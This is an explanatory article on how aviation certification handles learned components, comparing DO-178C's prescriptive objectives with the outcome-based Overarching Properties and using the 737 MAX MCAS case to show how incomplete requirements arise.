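# Assurance cases for machine learning under prescriptive and outcome-based certification

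## What certification asks of a learned system

Certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether a product may enter service. The maker of an aircraft or a braking system has to persuade the authority that the product is safe enough. One way to do this is with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case.

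A learned system has at least one component whose behaviour came from fitting to data rather than from a programmer's instructions, such as a neural network that recognises runways or chooses manoeuvres. Most certification practice was developed for parts that somebody designed and could explain piece by piece, and a trained network cannot be explained this way. Aviation has the fullest public record of attempts to address this problem.

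### Who applies and who decides

In civil aviation, the applicant is normally the manufacturer, and the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The applicant seeks a type certificate, which approves a design. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compliance with applicable requirements* (2009), requires the applicant to show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA then makes its own finding. Another rule in the Code, *Designation of applicable regulations* (2014), lets the FAA add special conditions to the general requirements.

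The regulations mostly specify what must be true of the aircraft, and applicants have some freedom in how they show it, which is called the means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, presents its methods as acceptable but not the only ones, and advises applicants to agree on theirs early. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets an applicant depart from the usual software standard, DO-178C, if the alternative gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. An applicant can therefore propose an assurance case as a means of compliance.

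### Severity and development assurance levels

How much work an authority expects depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each. Industry guidelines assign each class a development assurance level (DAL), a letter that indicates how rigorous the development work must be.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
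|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

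Engineers calculate the top figure from component failure rates and the way the design combines them, because nobody can confirm it by flying. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours. The FAA treats the calculated figure as a supplement to engineering judgement.

Such calculations suit parts that wear out or break, but not mistakes. The FAA guidance distinguishes a failure, in which something stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, which may later cause a failure. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple system, but according to the guidance it may be impossible in a complex one, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in. Developers of complex systems instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to give adequate confidence that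 they have found and corrected their errors. The DAL grades the rigour of this work, which increases with the severity of the possible effect.

Under that distinction, a learned component's flaws are errors. A network with fixed weights that misjudges a certain input will misjudge it every time, though nothing has broken. Component failure rates capture little about this kind of flaw, so certification has to rely on development assurance, whose methods depend on a readable design.

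### What an assurance case contains

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers, maintains a widely used notation for assurance cases. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes an assurance case as a reasoned argument, with a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Its building blocks are few:

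- A claim is a statement that is either true or false.
- An argument is a connected series of claims in which the lower ones support the one at the top.
- Evidence is whatever the lowest claims rest on, such as test results, analyses or records of reviews.
- Context fixes the scope of a claim and the meaning of its terms.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and all the argument beneath it depends on its being true.

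Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, supply a convenient system to argue about. They imagine a drone for pipeline inspection, fire surveillance or search and rescue. One of its subsystems chooses a manoeuvre when a collision threatens, and it relies on machine learning where an older design might have used a lookup table. A bare assurance case for that subsystem could consist of four claims:

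1. The manoeuvre subsystem is fit for use on this drone.
2. The written requirements say everything that the operator, the regulator and the safety engineers need from it, and say it accurately.
3. The trained network does what the requirements say.
4. Whatever else the network does is harmless.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 together support claim 1. The evidence for claim 2 might be the record of a review with drone pilots, the evidence for claim 3 the results of simulated encounters, and the evidence for claim 4 the results of a search for odd behaviour. The drone's weight and the airspace it may use are part of the context. One assumption might be that other aircraft broadcast their positions accurately. If they don't, the simulations may have tested the wrong conditions.

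Goal Structuring Notation represents such a case as a diagram, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles and arrows showing support. The Friendly Argument Notation, which Holloway devised at NASA, uses text in a fixed pattern: "Believing this conclusion is justified by applying this reasoning to these premises."

An argument can be weak in either notation. The SCSC standard warns that using its notation does not establish that an argument is true, and the international standard on assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines terms and structure but sets no requirements for the quality of the content. Wasson and Holloway avoid the term "assurance case" because different groups use it for different sets of documents, and focus instead on the argument those documents contain. They call an argument cogent if it rationally justifies believing the conclusion to the required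 standard of confidence. Even a cogent argument does not make its conclusion certain, and reviewers still have to check each step for defeaters, the practitioners' term for reasons to doubt it.

### Where a network's behaviour comes from

Supporting claims 3 and 4 is laborious but familiar work for ordinary software, whereas for a neural network it is hard because of how engineers make one.

A neural network is a long formula. Its inputs are numbers, here perhaps the distance, bearing and speed of the other aircraft. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The final outputs are also numbers, here a score for each possible manoeuvre. In symbols, the whole formula is $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is all the weights.

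In supervised training, engineers collect $N$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with the answer $y_i$ that they regard as right. They also choose a loss function $\ell$, which measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

The weights start random. A program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss $L$, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\nabla L(w)$ contains the slope of the loss for each weight and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training and, if they are satisfied,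 freeze the weights.

The written requirements are not part of that loop and influence its outcome only through the engineers' choice of examples, answers, loss and network. A programmer who has to implement "give way to gliders" breaks the requirement into smaller ones and writes some lines of code for each, so a reviewer can trace any line back to the requirement it implements. A reviewer can't do this with a weight, because nearly every example has changed nearly every weight, and even a small network with five inputs, six inner layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,305 adjustable numbers. Training again from a different random start will typically give different numbers but much the same answers on the test examples. The particular values can't be treated as consequences of the requirements, because many other values would have worked as well.

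This weakens two standard checks, requirements-based testing and structural coverage analysis, which Wasson and Holloway judge less meaningful or inapplicable for their manoeuvre subsystem. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A network performs essentially the same multiplications whatever the input, so a few tests can exercise all the code and reveal very little. Requirements-based tests still show whether the answer is right at the inputs tried, but a reviewer has no readable logic from which to infer the answers in between.

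### The three Overarching Properties

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are a plain-language version of the Overarching Properties. An international working group that grew out of an FAA workshop in 2015 proposed them as a sufficient basis for approving a product on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines them, in a document that explains the idea but is not official guidance:

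- Intent: the defined intended behaviour must be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation must be "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior".
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has "no unacceptable impact".

Desired behaviour means the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of the desired behaviour, typically a set of requirements. The working group avoided the word "requirements" because engineers who think they already know a term tend to ignore its definition. The implementation is the item, or combination of items, for which the applicant seeks approval, where an item is a piece of hardware or software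 with clear boundaries. An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment.

Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known normal and abnormal conditions, external and internal, in which the system operates. Holloway warns against the extremes of dismissing whatever seems very improbable and demanding that developers consider everything anyone could imagine. Judging from history, Holloway considers the first more dangerous.

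Work on learned systems uses a related term, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Foreseeable conditions can fall outside the ODD. For example, the drone's ODD might be daylight, below a certain height, with no ice. A gust could foreseeably carry it above that height, so someone has to specify what the subsystem should do then. This matters more for a network than for a lookup table, because a network returns a definite answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

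The properties are now used on demanding learned systems, at least in research. An FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), uses them as the basis of its arguments for a system at the strictest assurance level.

### Wanted, written and built

The definitions relate three things: what people want, the written description of the system, and the system as built. Intent is about whether the description matches what people want. Correctness is about whether the built system matches the description. Innocuity is about whether anything in the built system that isn't in the description does harm.

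None of the three properties directly compares the finished system with the behavior people want from it. An applicant has to show that match in two steps: that the written specification captures the wanted behavior, and that the system meets the specification. Engineers who train a network on examples tend to go straight from examples of the wanted behavior to a product, so the specification may have little detail. An applicant who relies on the properties has to go back and complete it.

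Some invented behaviours of the drone's manoeuvre subsystem show which property catches which gap.

| Behaviour | Wanted | Written | Built | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dodge downwards over people on the ground | yes | no | no | Intent |
| Give way to gliders | yes | yes | no | Correctness |
| Climb sharply whenever two sensor readings happen to be equal | no | no | yes | Innocuity |
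| Keep 500 metres away, where the operator meant 500 feet | no | yes | yes | Intent |
| Turn more gently in strong wind, a habit picked up from pilots' examples | yes | no | yes | Intent and Innocuity |

The sharp climb breaches Innocuity only if it can do harm, for instance by taking the drone into other traffic. Testing against requirements will never reveal a fault like the 500-metre rule, since the product does exactly what is specified. The gentle turn is good behaviour, but nobody recorded the need for it, so the record is incomplete and the applicant must also show that the turn is safe. Unrecorded behaviour of this kind is rare in hand-written code but common in trained systems, because training examples carry more information than the people who chose them stated.

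Holloway notes that the properties can hold or fail separately, but that approval requires all of them, except possibly for products that cannot affect safety. For example, Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, report on a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its assessors could establish Innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they could not show that the data represented real conditions well enough.

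### What the properties take for granted

The Overarching Properties do not cover performing the safety assessment, in which engineers identify the ways a system can fail, classify the effects, set safety objectives and check the design against them. The properties require that the assessment be recorded and that it address the whole implementation, but they include no test of whether the engineers did it well.

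Two of the properties nevertheless depend on the assessment. Desired behaviour includes the needs that the assessment identifies, and an impact counts as unacceptable only if it compromises the assessment. A system can therefore satisfy both Intent and Innocuity despite a hazard that the assessors overlooked. If nobody had thought about people on the ground, for example, the first row of the table would no longer apply, because there would be no expressed need missing from the written record.

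The properties also assume that stakeholders know enough to say what they want. An applicant has to state this assumption but not justify it. Holloway defends this by citing aviation's record, in which authorities have long inferred competence from successful adherence to the rules, and adds that the working group could turn the assumption into a constraint if experience showed it to be wrong. But that record comes from systems whose behaviour people could specify. Engineers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot write the rule down. They would struggle, for example, to define in words what a runway looks like through a camera in haze.

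Holloway acknowledges that the sufficiency of the three properties is an assumption. From 2016 to 2019 the group challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still deserves rejection, and nobody did. This is limited support, because any flaw serious enough to block approval must violate some need, and a defender can always reply that the need belonged in the desired behaviour from the start. That makes sufficiency nearly true by definition and leaves most of the risk in the two assumptions.

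## Prescriptive and outcome-based certification compared

The Overarching Properties leave an applicant much more to argue than the usual route to approval for airborne software does. Under prescriptive certification, experts agree in advance on a list of objectives and activities, and the applicant shows that it carried them out. Under outcome-based certification, the applicant shows that the product has the required properties, and it chooses and justifies how to show this. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is the main example of the prescriptive approach, and the Overarching Properties are the best-documented attempt at an outcome-based one.

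### How DO-178C works

RTCA, an American standards organisation, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite. It increased the number of software levels, which correspond to DALs A to E, and added tables of objectives for each level. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, met from 2005 to 2011 to produce DO-178C, with instructions to keep it compatible with the previous edition wherever possible.

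EASA describes the guidance as consisting of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been satisfied. One objective is that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, are accurate and consistent. Reviewing them would be an activity, and the record of the review would be evidence. Other objectives require the finished code to comply with the high-level requirements, withstand abnormal inputs and be compatible with the computer that will run it. Others cover how the work is done, including planning, quality assurance and control over changes.

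The number of objectives depends on the level. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives 26 for Level D, 62 for Level C, 69 for Level B and 71 for Level A. Level E has none. The company's *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of the 71 as related to verification. The largest increase is between Levels D and C, where developers have to start verifying the software's internal design as well as its outward behaviour. Levels B and A add few objectives, but more of the objectives require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

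EASA expects an applicant who uses the standard to satisfy all the objectives for its software's level, but the applicant may replace the standard's activities with others if the authority approves. The applicant proposes its choice of activities early, in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. Once the authority has accepted the plan, the applicant does the work and submits a summary of what it accomplished.

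### The argument DO-178C leaves implicit

This process does not require anyone to explain why meeting 71 objectives makes software safe enough to fly. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written at NASA for the FAA, tried to recover that explanation by setting out, as an assurance case, the argument that DO-178C contains or implies. Holloway and Graydon kept to the standard's wording, avoided guessing at reasons it did not give, and did not judge the argument until they had written all of it. The MITRE Corporation had earlier mapped DO-178B onto an assurance case chapter by chapter, with a top claim that the developers had taken the standard's considerations into account. Holloway and Graydon wanted a top claim about the software rather than about compliance.

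At Level D, the simplest, their main argument comes to this:

- Conclusion: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
- Premise: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
- Premise: the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.
- Assumption: a separate safety process ensures that the requirements include everything needed for an adequate level of safety.

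Both premises are about correctness, while the conclusion is partly about safety. Correct software is not always safe, and in aviation correctness implies safety only because of the assumption. If the system requirements overlook a known hazard, a developer can follow DO-178C faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon report that airborne software engineers understand this well, but warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in a field where software developers usually write their own requirements. Machine-learning teams are closer to that field than to traditional avionics.

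DO-178C has objectives for showing that requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the level above. No objective directly requires the applicant to show that the high-level or low-level software requirements are complete. The standard's text lists completeness among the characteristics that the project's documents should have, but Holloway and Graydon could include it in their argument only as an assumption.

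In many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why a group of objectives is enough, so the reasoning step in the reconstruction merely states that it is. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to compile a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why a given objective belonged at a given level.

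This becomes a problem when the technology changes, because an engineer who doesn't know why an objective is on the list will find it hard to tell whether a substitute does the same job. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar gap in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions that machinery makers use. Engineers following it assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) and choose from tables of measures for that level. The standard has no metric for how effective the software measures are, so anyone drawing up a similar table for machine learning would have no figure to match.

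### How the Overarching Properties came to rely on arguments

The FAA held the first workshop on what became the Overarching Properties in December 2015. Daw and Holloway give the year as 2005, but this is a misprint, since they place the follow-up meetings in April and July 2016, and the timeline in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (Holloway, 2022) gives 2015. The aim was to condense the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems into a small set of "meta-objectives", and the reconstruction of DO-178C's argument contributed to the first draft. The group later dropped the term "meta-objectives" because it invited comparison with the objectives in DO-178C. Holloway recalls that reactions to the public presentation in September 2016 ranged from anger to eagerness.

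The group originally planned something closer to a checklist, and through 2017 and 2018 it tried to write fixed criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Some criteria applied to the product directly and others to the applicant's processes, on the theory that good enough processes would ensure a product with the properties. A European research project called RESSAC tried out the properties in several case studies, which by the summer of 2018 had exposed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria. The group published the properties without criteria in 2019 and turned to explicit arguments instead, for which Wasson and Holloway wrote their guide. This is some evidence that a general list of criteria is hard to write, though a few case studies cannot show that it is impossible.

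Outcome-based certification gives an applicant more to negotiate. With DO-178C, the parties start from agreed objectives and negotiate the activities. Daw and Holloway explain that the properties are for technology that has no agreed objectives yet, so the applicant also has to propose and justify the objectives.

Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, describe how the Overarching Properties might apply to one component of a drone, an on-board model that estimates the drone's dynamics in flight. The control system uses these estimates to steer around obstacles. DO-178C suits such software poorly because it calls for detailed, tested requirements on the intermediate steps of the calculation, whose particular values don't matter as long as the final estimates are accurate and the software runs safely. The paper therefore proposes using the Overarching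 Properties for this component and existing standards for the rest of the system.

Under the proposal, the applicant submits a planned argument with its software plan. The authority replies with rebuttals, and the exchange continues until the two agree. The applicant then refines the argument as the project proceeds, tells the authority about significant changes, and submits the final version with its evidence for another round of rebuttals.

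### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

"Outcome-based" can mean arguing that a product has a property or measuring the product's performance against a threshold. The Overarching Properties call for argument and contain no numbers. An applicant may support the argument with evidence about how it developed the product. Daw and Holloway note that an applicant can show Correctness either by demonstrating that the final implementation meets its specification or by following a development process that systematically ensures this.

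A threshold is easier to check, but somebody has to choose one that is both suitable and achievable. For a safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508, the target is a failure probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 each time the function has to act. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate of trained models on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even when developers had taken many of the usual precautions. On those figures, the best models fail ten times as often as the loosest SIL 4 target allows. The comparison is rough, because models have improved since 2022 and a misclassification is not always a dangerous failure. Meeting the target would not be enough for compliance, because IEC 61508 applies its probability targets only to random hardware faults and counts every software fault as systematic.

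A single case can use both argument and measurement. In the drone example, engineers compare each output of the on-board model with that of a slower, highly accurate model. An output passes if it is within a conservative margin or if further analysis shows that the drone would still behave safely. The applicant still has to argue that the margin is the right threshold, that the slower model is accurate enough to serve as the reference, and that the test cases cover all the conditions in which the drone may fly.

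Adler and Klaes propose a similar combination for trained models. The developers would claim both that they had reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability met a target. Design and training work supports the first claim, while the second depends on testing with data that represent real use.

### A difference of degree

Real certification schemes mix the two paradigms. DO-178C fixes objectives, but the activities it lists are only suggestions, so Holloway and Graydon left nearly all of them out of their reconstruction. The Overarching Properties come with eight constraints on how an applicant may demonstrate them, several of which concern process. The applicant must define a process and follow it, set criteria for judging its evidence, and keep that evidence under change control. Its methods for showing Intent must be stronger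 at higher assurance levels. If it develops the product in stages, from requirements through design to code, it must also define how it will show that each stage is correct.

Holloway explains the need for process evidence by imagining a world with an infallible oracle. An authority there could ask the oracle whether a product had the three properties and would not need to know anything about how its makers built it. In the real world nobody can be certain that a product has them, so the authority still needs to see how the developers worked. Holloway also suggests that a company trying the properties for the first time could propose compliance with an existing standard as its process for ensuring them.

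Some schemes give the applicant even more freedom. In *Moving Towards Goal-Based Safety Management*, the railway safety engineer Becht thought the 2007 edition of Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 might be too flexible, because it let suppliers develop a system however they liked as long as they could justify its safety.

| Scheme | Settled in advance | Left to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Tables of measures for each integrity level | Choice among permitted combinations of measures |
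| DO-178C | Objectives for each software level | Activities |
| Overarching Properties | Three properties and eight constraints | Objectives, activities and the argument connecting them to the properties |
| Defence Standard 00-56 (2007) | The need for an explicit safety argument | Nearly everything else |

### Who has to show that nothing is missing

The choice between prescriptive and outcome-based certification makes the most practical difference to completeness, because someone has to show that the requirements, the checks and the search for unwanted behaviour have left out nothing important.

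Under DO-178C, most of the work of showing Intent happens outside the software project. System engineers and safety assessors supply the requirements, and the software team shows that its own, more detailed requirements comply with them. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant has to define what "complete" means for its product and argue that the written record covers everything the stakeholders need. Daw and colleagues treated the record for the on-board model as complete if it specified the drone's dynamics and the requirements for accuracy, robustness, memory and timing. An assessor who accepted that definition would already have accepted much of the argument for Intent, so the definition needs as much scrutiny as the evidence.

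The DO-178C committee decided in advance how much checking is enough for Correctness by assigning objectives to levels. An applicant who has met all the assigned objectives does not have to show that they suffice. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant has to justify its methods and argue that they cover the foreseeable operating conditions. For machine-learning systems, Daw and Holloway put the required degree of robustness in the requirements, and therefore under Intent. They put the methods for testing it under Correctness, together with an argument that those methods are sufficient.

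Innocuity concerns behaviour that the requirements don't call for. Developers using DO-178C look for it mainly by tracing code to requirements and analysing structural coverage. They also have to tell the safety assessors about derived requirements, which come from design decisions instead of higher-level requirements. DO-178C therefore prescribes most of the search, whereas under the Overarching Properties the applicant has to devise it and argue that it was thorough. Daw and colleagues began by assuming that their on-board model had no unrequired behaviour, then listed reasons to doubt this and turned them into premises. Their list included known problems left open at release and numerical instability caused by approximations. An assessor would have to judge whether the list was complete enough, which takes some knowledge of how this kind of software fails.

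### What each approach has in its favour

With a fixed list of objectives, an applicant knows what approval will take before spending much on development, and its competitors face the same list. The authority also has less work to do because, as Daw and colleagues point out, experts have already evaluated and accepted the argument implicit in an existing standard. Assessors need only check whether the applicant's work satisfies the objectives. Adler and Klaes, who favour assurance cases, concede that a checklist can be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning. Holloway likewise grants that the current approach has a long and impressive practical record, although nobody has shown in the abstract that it is sufficient. The Overarching Properties have no comparable record.

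That record comes mostly from handwritten software. Daw and Holloway think that lists work well where people clearly agree on both the objectives and the means of achieving them, as they usually do with mature technology. Building such agreement is slow. Becht wrote in 2011 that a standard can take up to ten years to update. DO-178 took longer, with nineteen years between the B and C editions, and even then the committee's instructions limited it to updating the existing standard. The supplements to DO-178C cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, and a companion document covers software tools, but none of these documents deals with machine learning.

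An applicant with a learned component can therefore spend much effort on objectives that add little safety, while hazards peculiar to the technology get no attention. Writing the argument out makes this easier to notice, because every activity has to support some claim and a reviewer can ask whether it does. Adler and Klaes make a similar point about the standards for machinery and road vehicles. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires, but the argument that those documents demonstrate safety remains unstated. That did little harm while the assumptions behind the standard held, but the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple fails for a mobile robot that has to recognise people and steer around them.

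The practical evidence for the outcome-based approach is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Daw and Holloway list fourteen applications of the properties, including five to AI-enabled systems, and conclude that real and realistic projects are using them successfully. Many of these are demonstrators or retrospective exercises. They usefully show that engineers can write such arguments and that doing so exposes gaps, but they are weak evidence that authorities could assess the arguments quickly and consistently.

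### Objections to approval by argument, and the replies

Researchers in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, proposed assurance cases as a basis for certifying autonomous machinery and AI-based safety functions. They discussed the idea with experts from industry, accident insurers, workplace safety bodies and standards groups, and consistency was a central worry. Adler and Klaes, who took part, report that different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same case, but that they lack objective criteria for accepting one. One published framework they examined covers how to assess a case but not when to accept it. They also doubt that calculating a numerical degree of confidence would solve the problem, and cite research that found no plausible justification for relying on the proposed techniques when deciding whether to deploy critical systems.

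ExamAI's finding comes from discussion among experts, not from an experiment in which several auditors judged the same case. There is no measured baseline for disagreement among assessors under prescriptive certification either. Applicants using DO-178C also report differences among assessors, and Holloway and Graydon suggest this may be partly because the standard does not give the reasons behind its objectives. A fixed list of objectives probably reduces disagreement, since assessors at least agree on the questions, but it does not guarantee equal treatment.

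Becht observed that a certifier can use a prescriptive standard as a checklist but has to make a subjective judgement under a goal-based one. He expected many certifiers to pass that responsibility on to independent safety assessors. Suppliers also find it hard to agree a contract before the work begins, because there is no general answer to how much evidence is enough.

Other objections concern workload and skills. Daw and colleagues report concern that authorities could struggle if every argument has a different format and line of reasoning. According to Adler and Klaes, writing or auditing a case for an AI-based function requires a strong background in both safety assurance and data science, and people with both are extremely rare. Commercial secrecy makes auditing harder still, because a supplier can hide the inner part of its argument to protect its designs, which leaves fewer people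 to look for mistakes in it. Applicants also write the arguments for their own products, so they may look harder for support than for reasons to doubt.

Most of the replies involve putting some prescription back:

- Becht would keep the rules for managing safety work prescriptive, because they depend little on technology, and would have standards bodies write generic goals for development.
- Daw and colleagues suggest an approved library of argument patterns, and would limit the use of the properties to components that existing standards serve badly.
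- Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators fix the first steps of the argument, so that its high-level claims become legal requirements.

These measures should make verdicts more consistent and save assessors time. They also carry some of the risks of a checklist. If an approved pattern has a gap, every case that follows it may have the same gap, and applicants will have less reason to look for it.

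Daw and Holloway accept that approval by argument is partly a step towards a more routine process. They advise against automating the construction of assurance cases for a new technology, because applicants and authorities first have to work out by hand what counts as sufficient reasoning. Once experience has established an acceptable means of compliance, software could help collect evidence and suggest lines of argument. The first few applicants benefit little from such software, since they have to persuade an authority that has no earlier case to compare with theirs.

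## Showing that the requirements are complete

To show Intent, an applicant has to show that the written requirements are correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check, because a reviewer can ask pilots, safety engineers and regulators whether each requirement is right. Completeness is harder because the reviewer has to look for missing requirements.

Testing does little to show that requirements are complete. Suppose people want a system to have two properties, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, but the engineers write down only $\varphi_1$. A system with $\varphi_1$ will pass every test derived from the requirements, however many there are, even if it lacks $\varphi_2$. Structural coverage analysis doesn't reveal the gap either, because there is usually no code for a requirement that nobody wrote.

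### The gaps in the requirements for MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of gaps in the requirements for software written entirely by programmers, without machine learning. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the aircraft's flight control computer, moves the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too high. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, one operated by Lion Air from Jakarta in October 2018 and one operated by Ethiopian Airlines from Addis Ababa in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading.

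Boeing's requirements covered the accidents in general terms. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS was to have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and was not to "interfere with dive recovery". The committee concluded that MCAS failed to meet these requirements on both flights, which would make the accidents failures of Correctness. But neither requirement is specific enough to test. Someone first has to decide how large a stabiliser movement is objectionable, how often it may recur, and what else the pilots may be dealing with at the time, and the gaps were in these details.

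One gap concerned false inputs. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. Another gap concerned repeated commands. After the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again, and could keep doing so for as long as the false reading lasted. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft, it listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues.

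Both gaps rested on assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt high control forces would immediately re-trim the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, traced this assumption to FAA guidance and found that the accident crews had not behaved that way. Boeing had evidence that the assumption mattered, since its internal documents from 2015 onwards gave a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds and described a reaction slower than 10 seconds as catastrophic. Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA.

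Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activation of MCAS and judged it no worse than a single activation. They summarised their reasons in an email but left them out of the formal certification records. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The committee cites Indonesian investigators, who found in a simulator that two activations without any correction by the pilot made the control column too heavy to move.

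Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it from high-speed turns to low speeds and raising the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessment or adequately reviewed its assumptions after such changes. Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic, which meant the design did not need a second sensor. Because the assessors underrated the severity, they had no reason to write the missing requirement.

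Experienced reviewers are the usual safeguard against such gaps, but they need the relevant facts. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that Boeing had found slow pilot reactions to be catastrophic.

Incomplete requirements were only one of the problems. The House Transportation Committee also criticised commercial pressure, the removal of MCAS from pilots' manuals, and the FAA's delegation of checks to Boeing, which had responsibility for 79 of 91 certification tasks by November 2016. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review panel, concluded that as systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every scenario, and where they don't, an applicant can comply with all of them and still produce an unsafe aircraft. The same is true of any fixed list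 of objectives. An explicit argument based on Boeing's safety assessment would have had the same gaps as the assessment.

### Specifications that engineers can act on

People can agree on a requirement about "objectionable interaction" without knowing how to check it. In the 2022 NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe uses "actionable specification" for a requirement that engineers have refined into a precise statement of what the system must do. It is usually a relation between inputs and outputs. If the initial conditions $\psi$ hold and the system runs, it must finish in a state where $\varphi$ is true. Given $\varphi$, engineers can also work out what counts as undesired behaviour.

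Goodloe argues that actionable specifications are what make assurance possible, because the main methods all need one:

- A tester needs a test oracle, which is a way of telling whether a given output is right.
- A formal proof that a network $f$ behaves properly has to show that $\varphi(x, f(x))$ holds for every input $x$ in some domain, so it needs a $\varphi$.
- A runtime monitor, which checks the system's outputs while it operates, needs a rule to check them against.

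The practical advice is therefore to use machine learning in safety-critical systems where actionable specifications exist, and to keep requiring them where they don't.

Collision avoidance is one of the easier cases. ACAS Xu warns of possible collisions between aircraft and recommends horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Engineers already know how to build conventional systems that do this, so they can write down what a learned version must do. The inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed, from which engineers can calculate whether two aircraft have come too close. The drone's manoeuvre subsystem belongs to this group.

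For perception tasks, the examples are the only specification that engineers have. Goodloe points out that they may have many gigabytes of bird photographs, but it is unclear what a specification of a hummingbird would look like.

One property of perception networks that engineers can specify precisely is local robustness. A classifier $N$ has it at an input $x_0$ if small changes to that input leave the classification the same:

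$$\forall x.\ \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta \Rightarrow N(x) = N(x_0)$$

Here $\delta$ sets how small the changes are. Goodloe attributes much of researchers' interest in this property to the shortage of others like it. It has little value for Intent, because a network that mistakes every taxiway for a runway can still satisfy the formula, which requires only that the answer stay the same, not that it be right.

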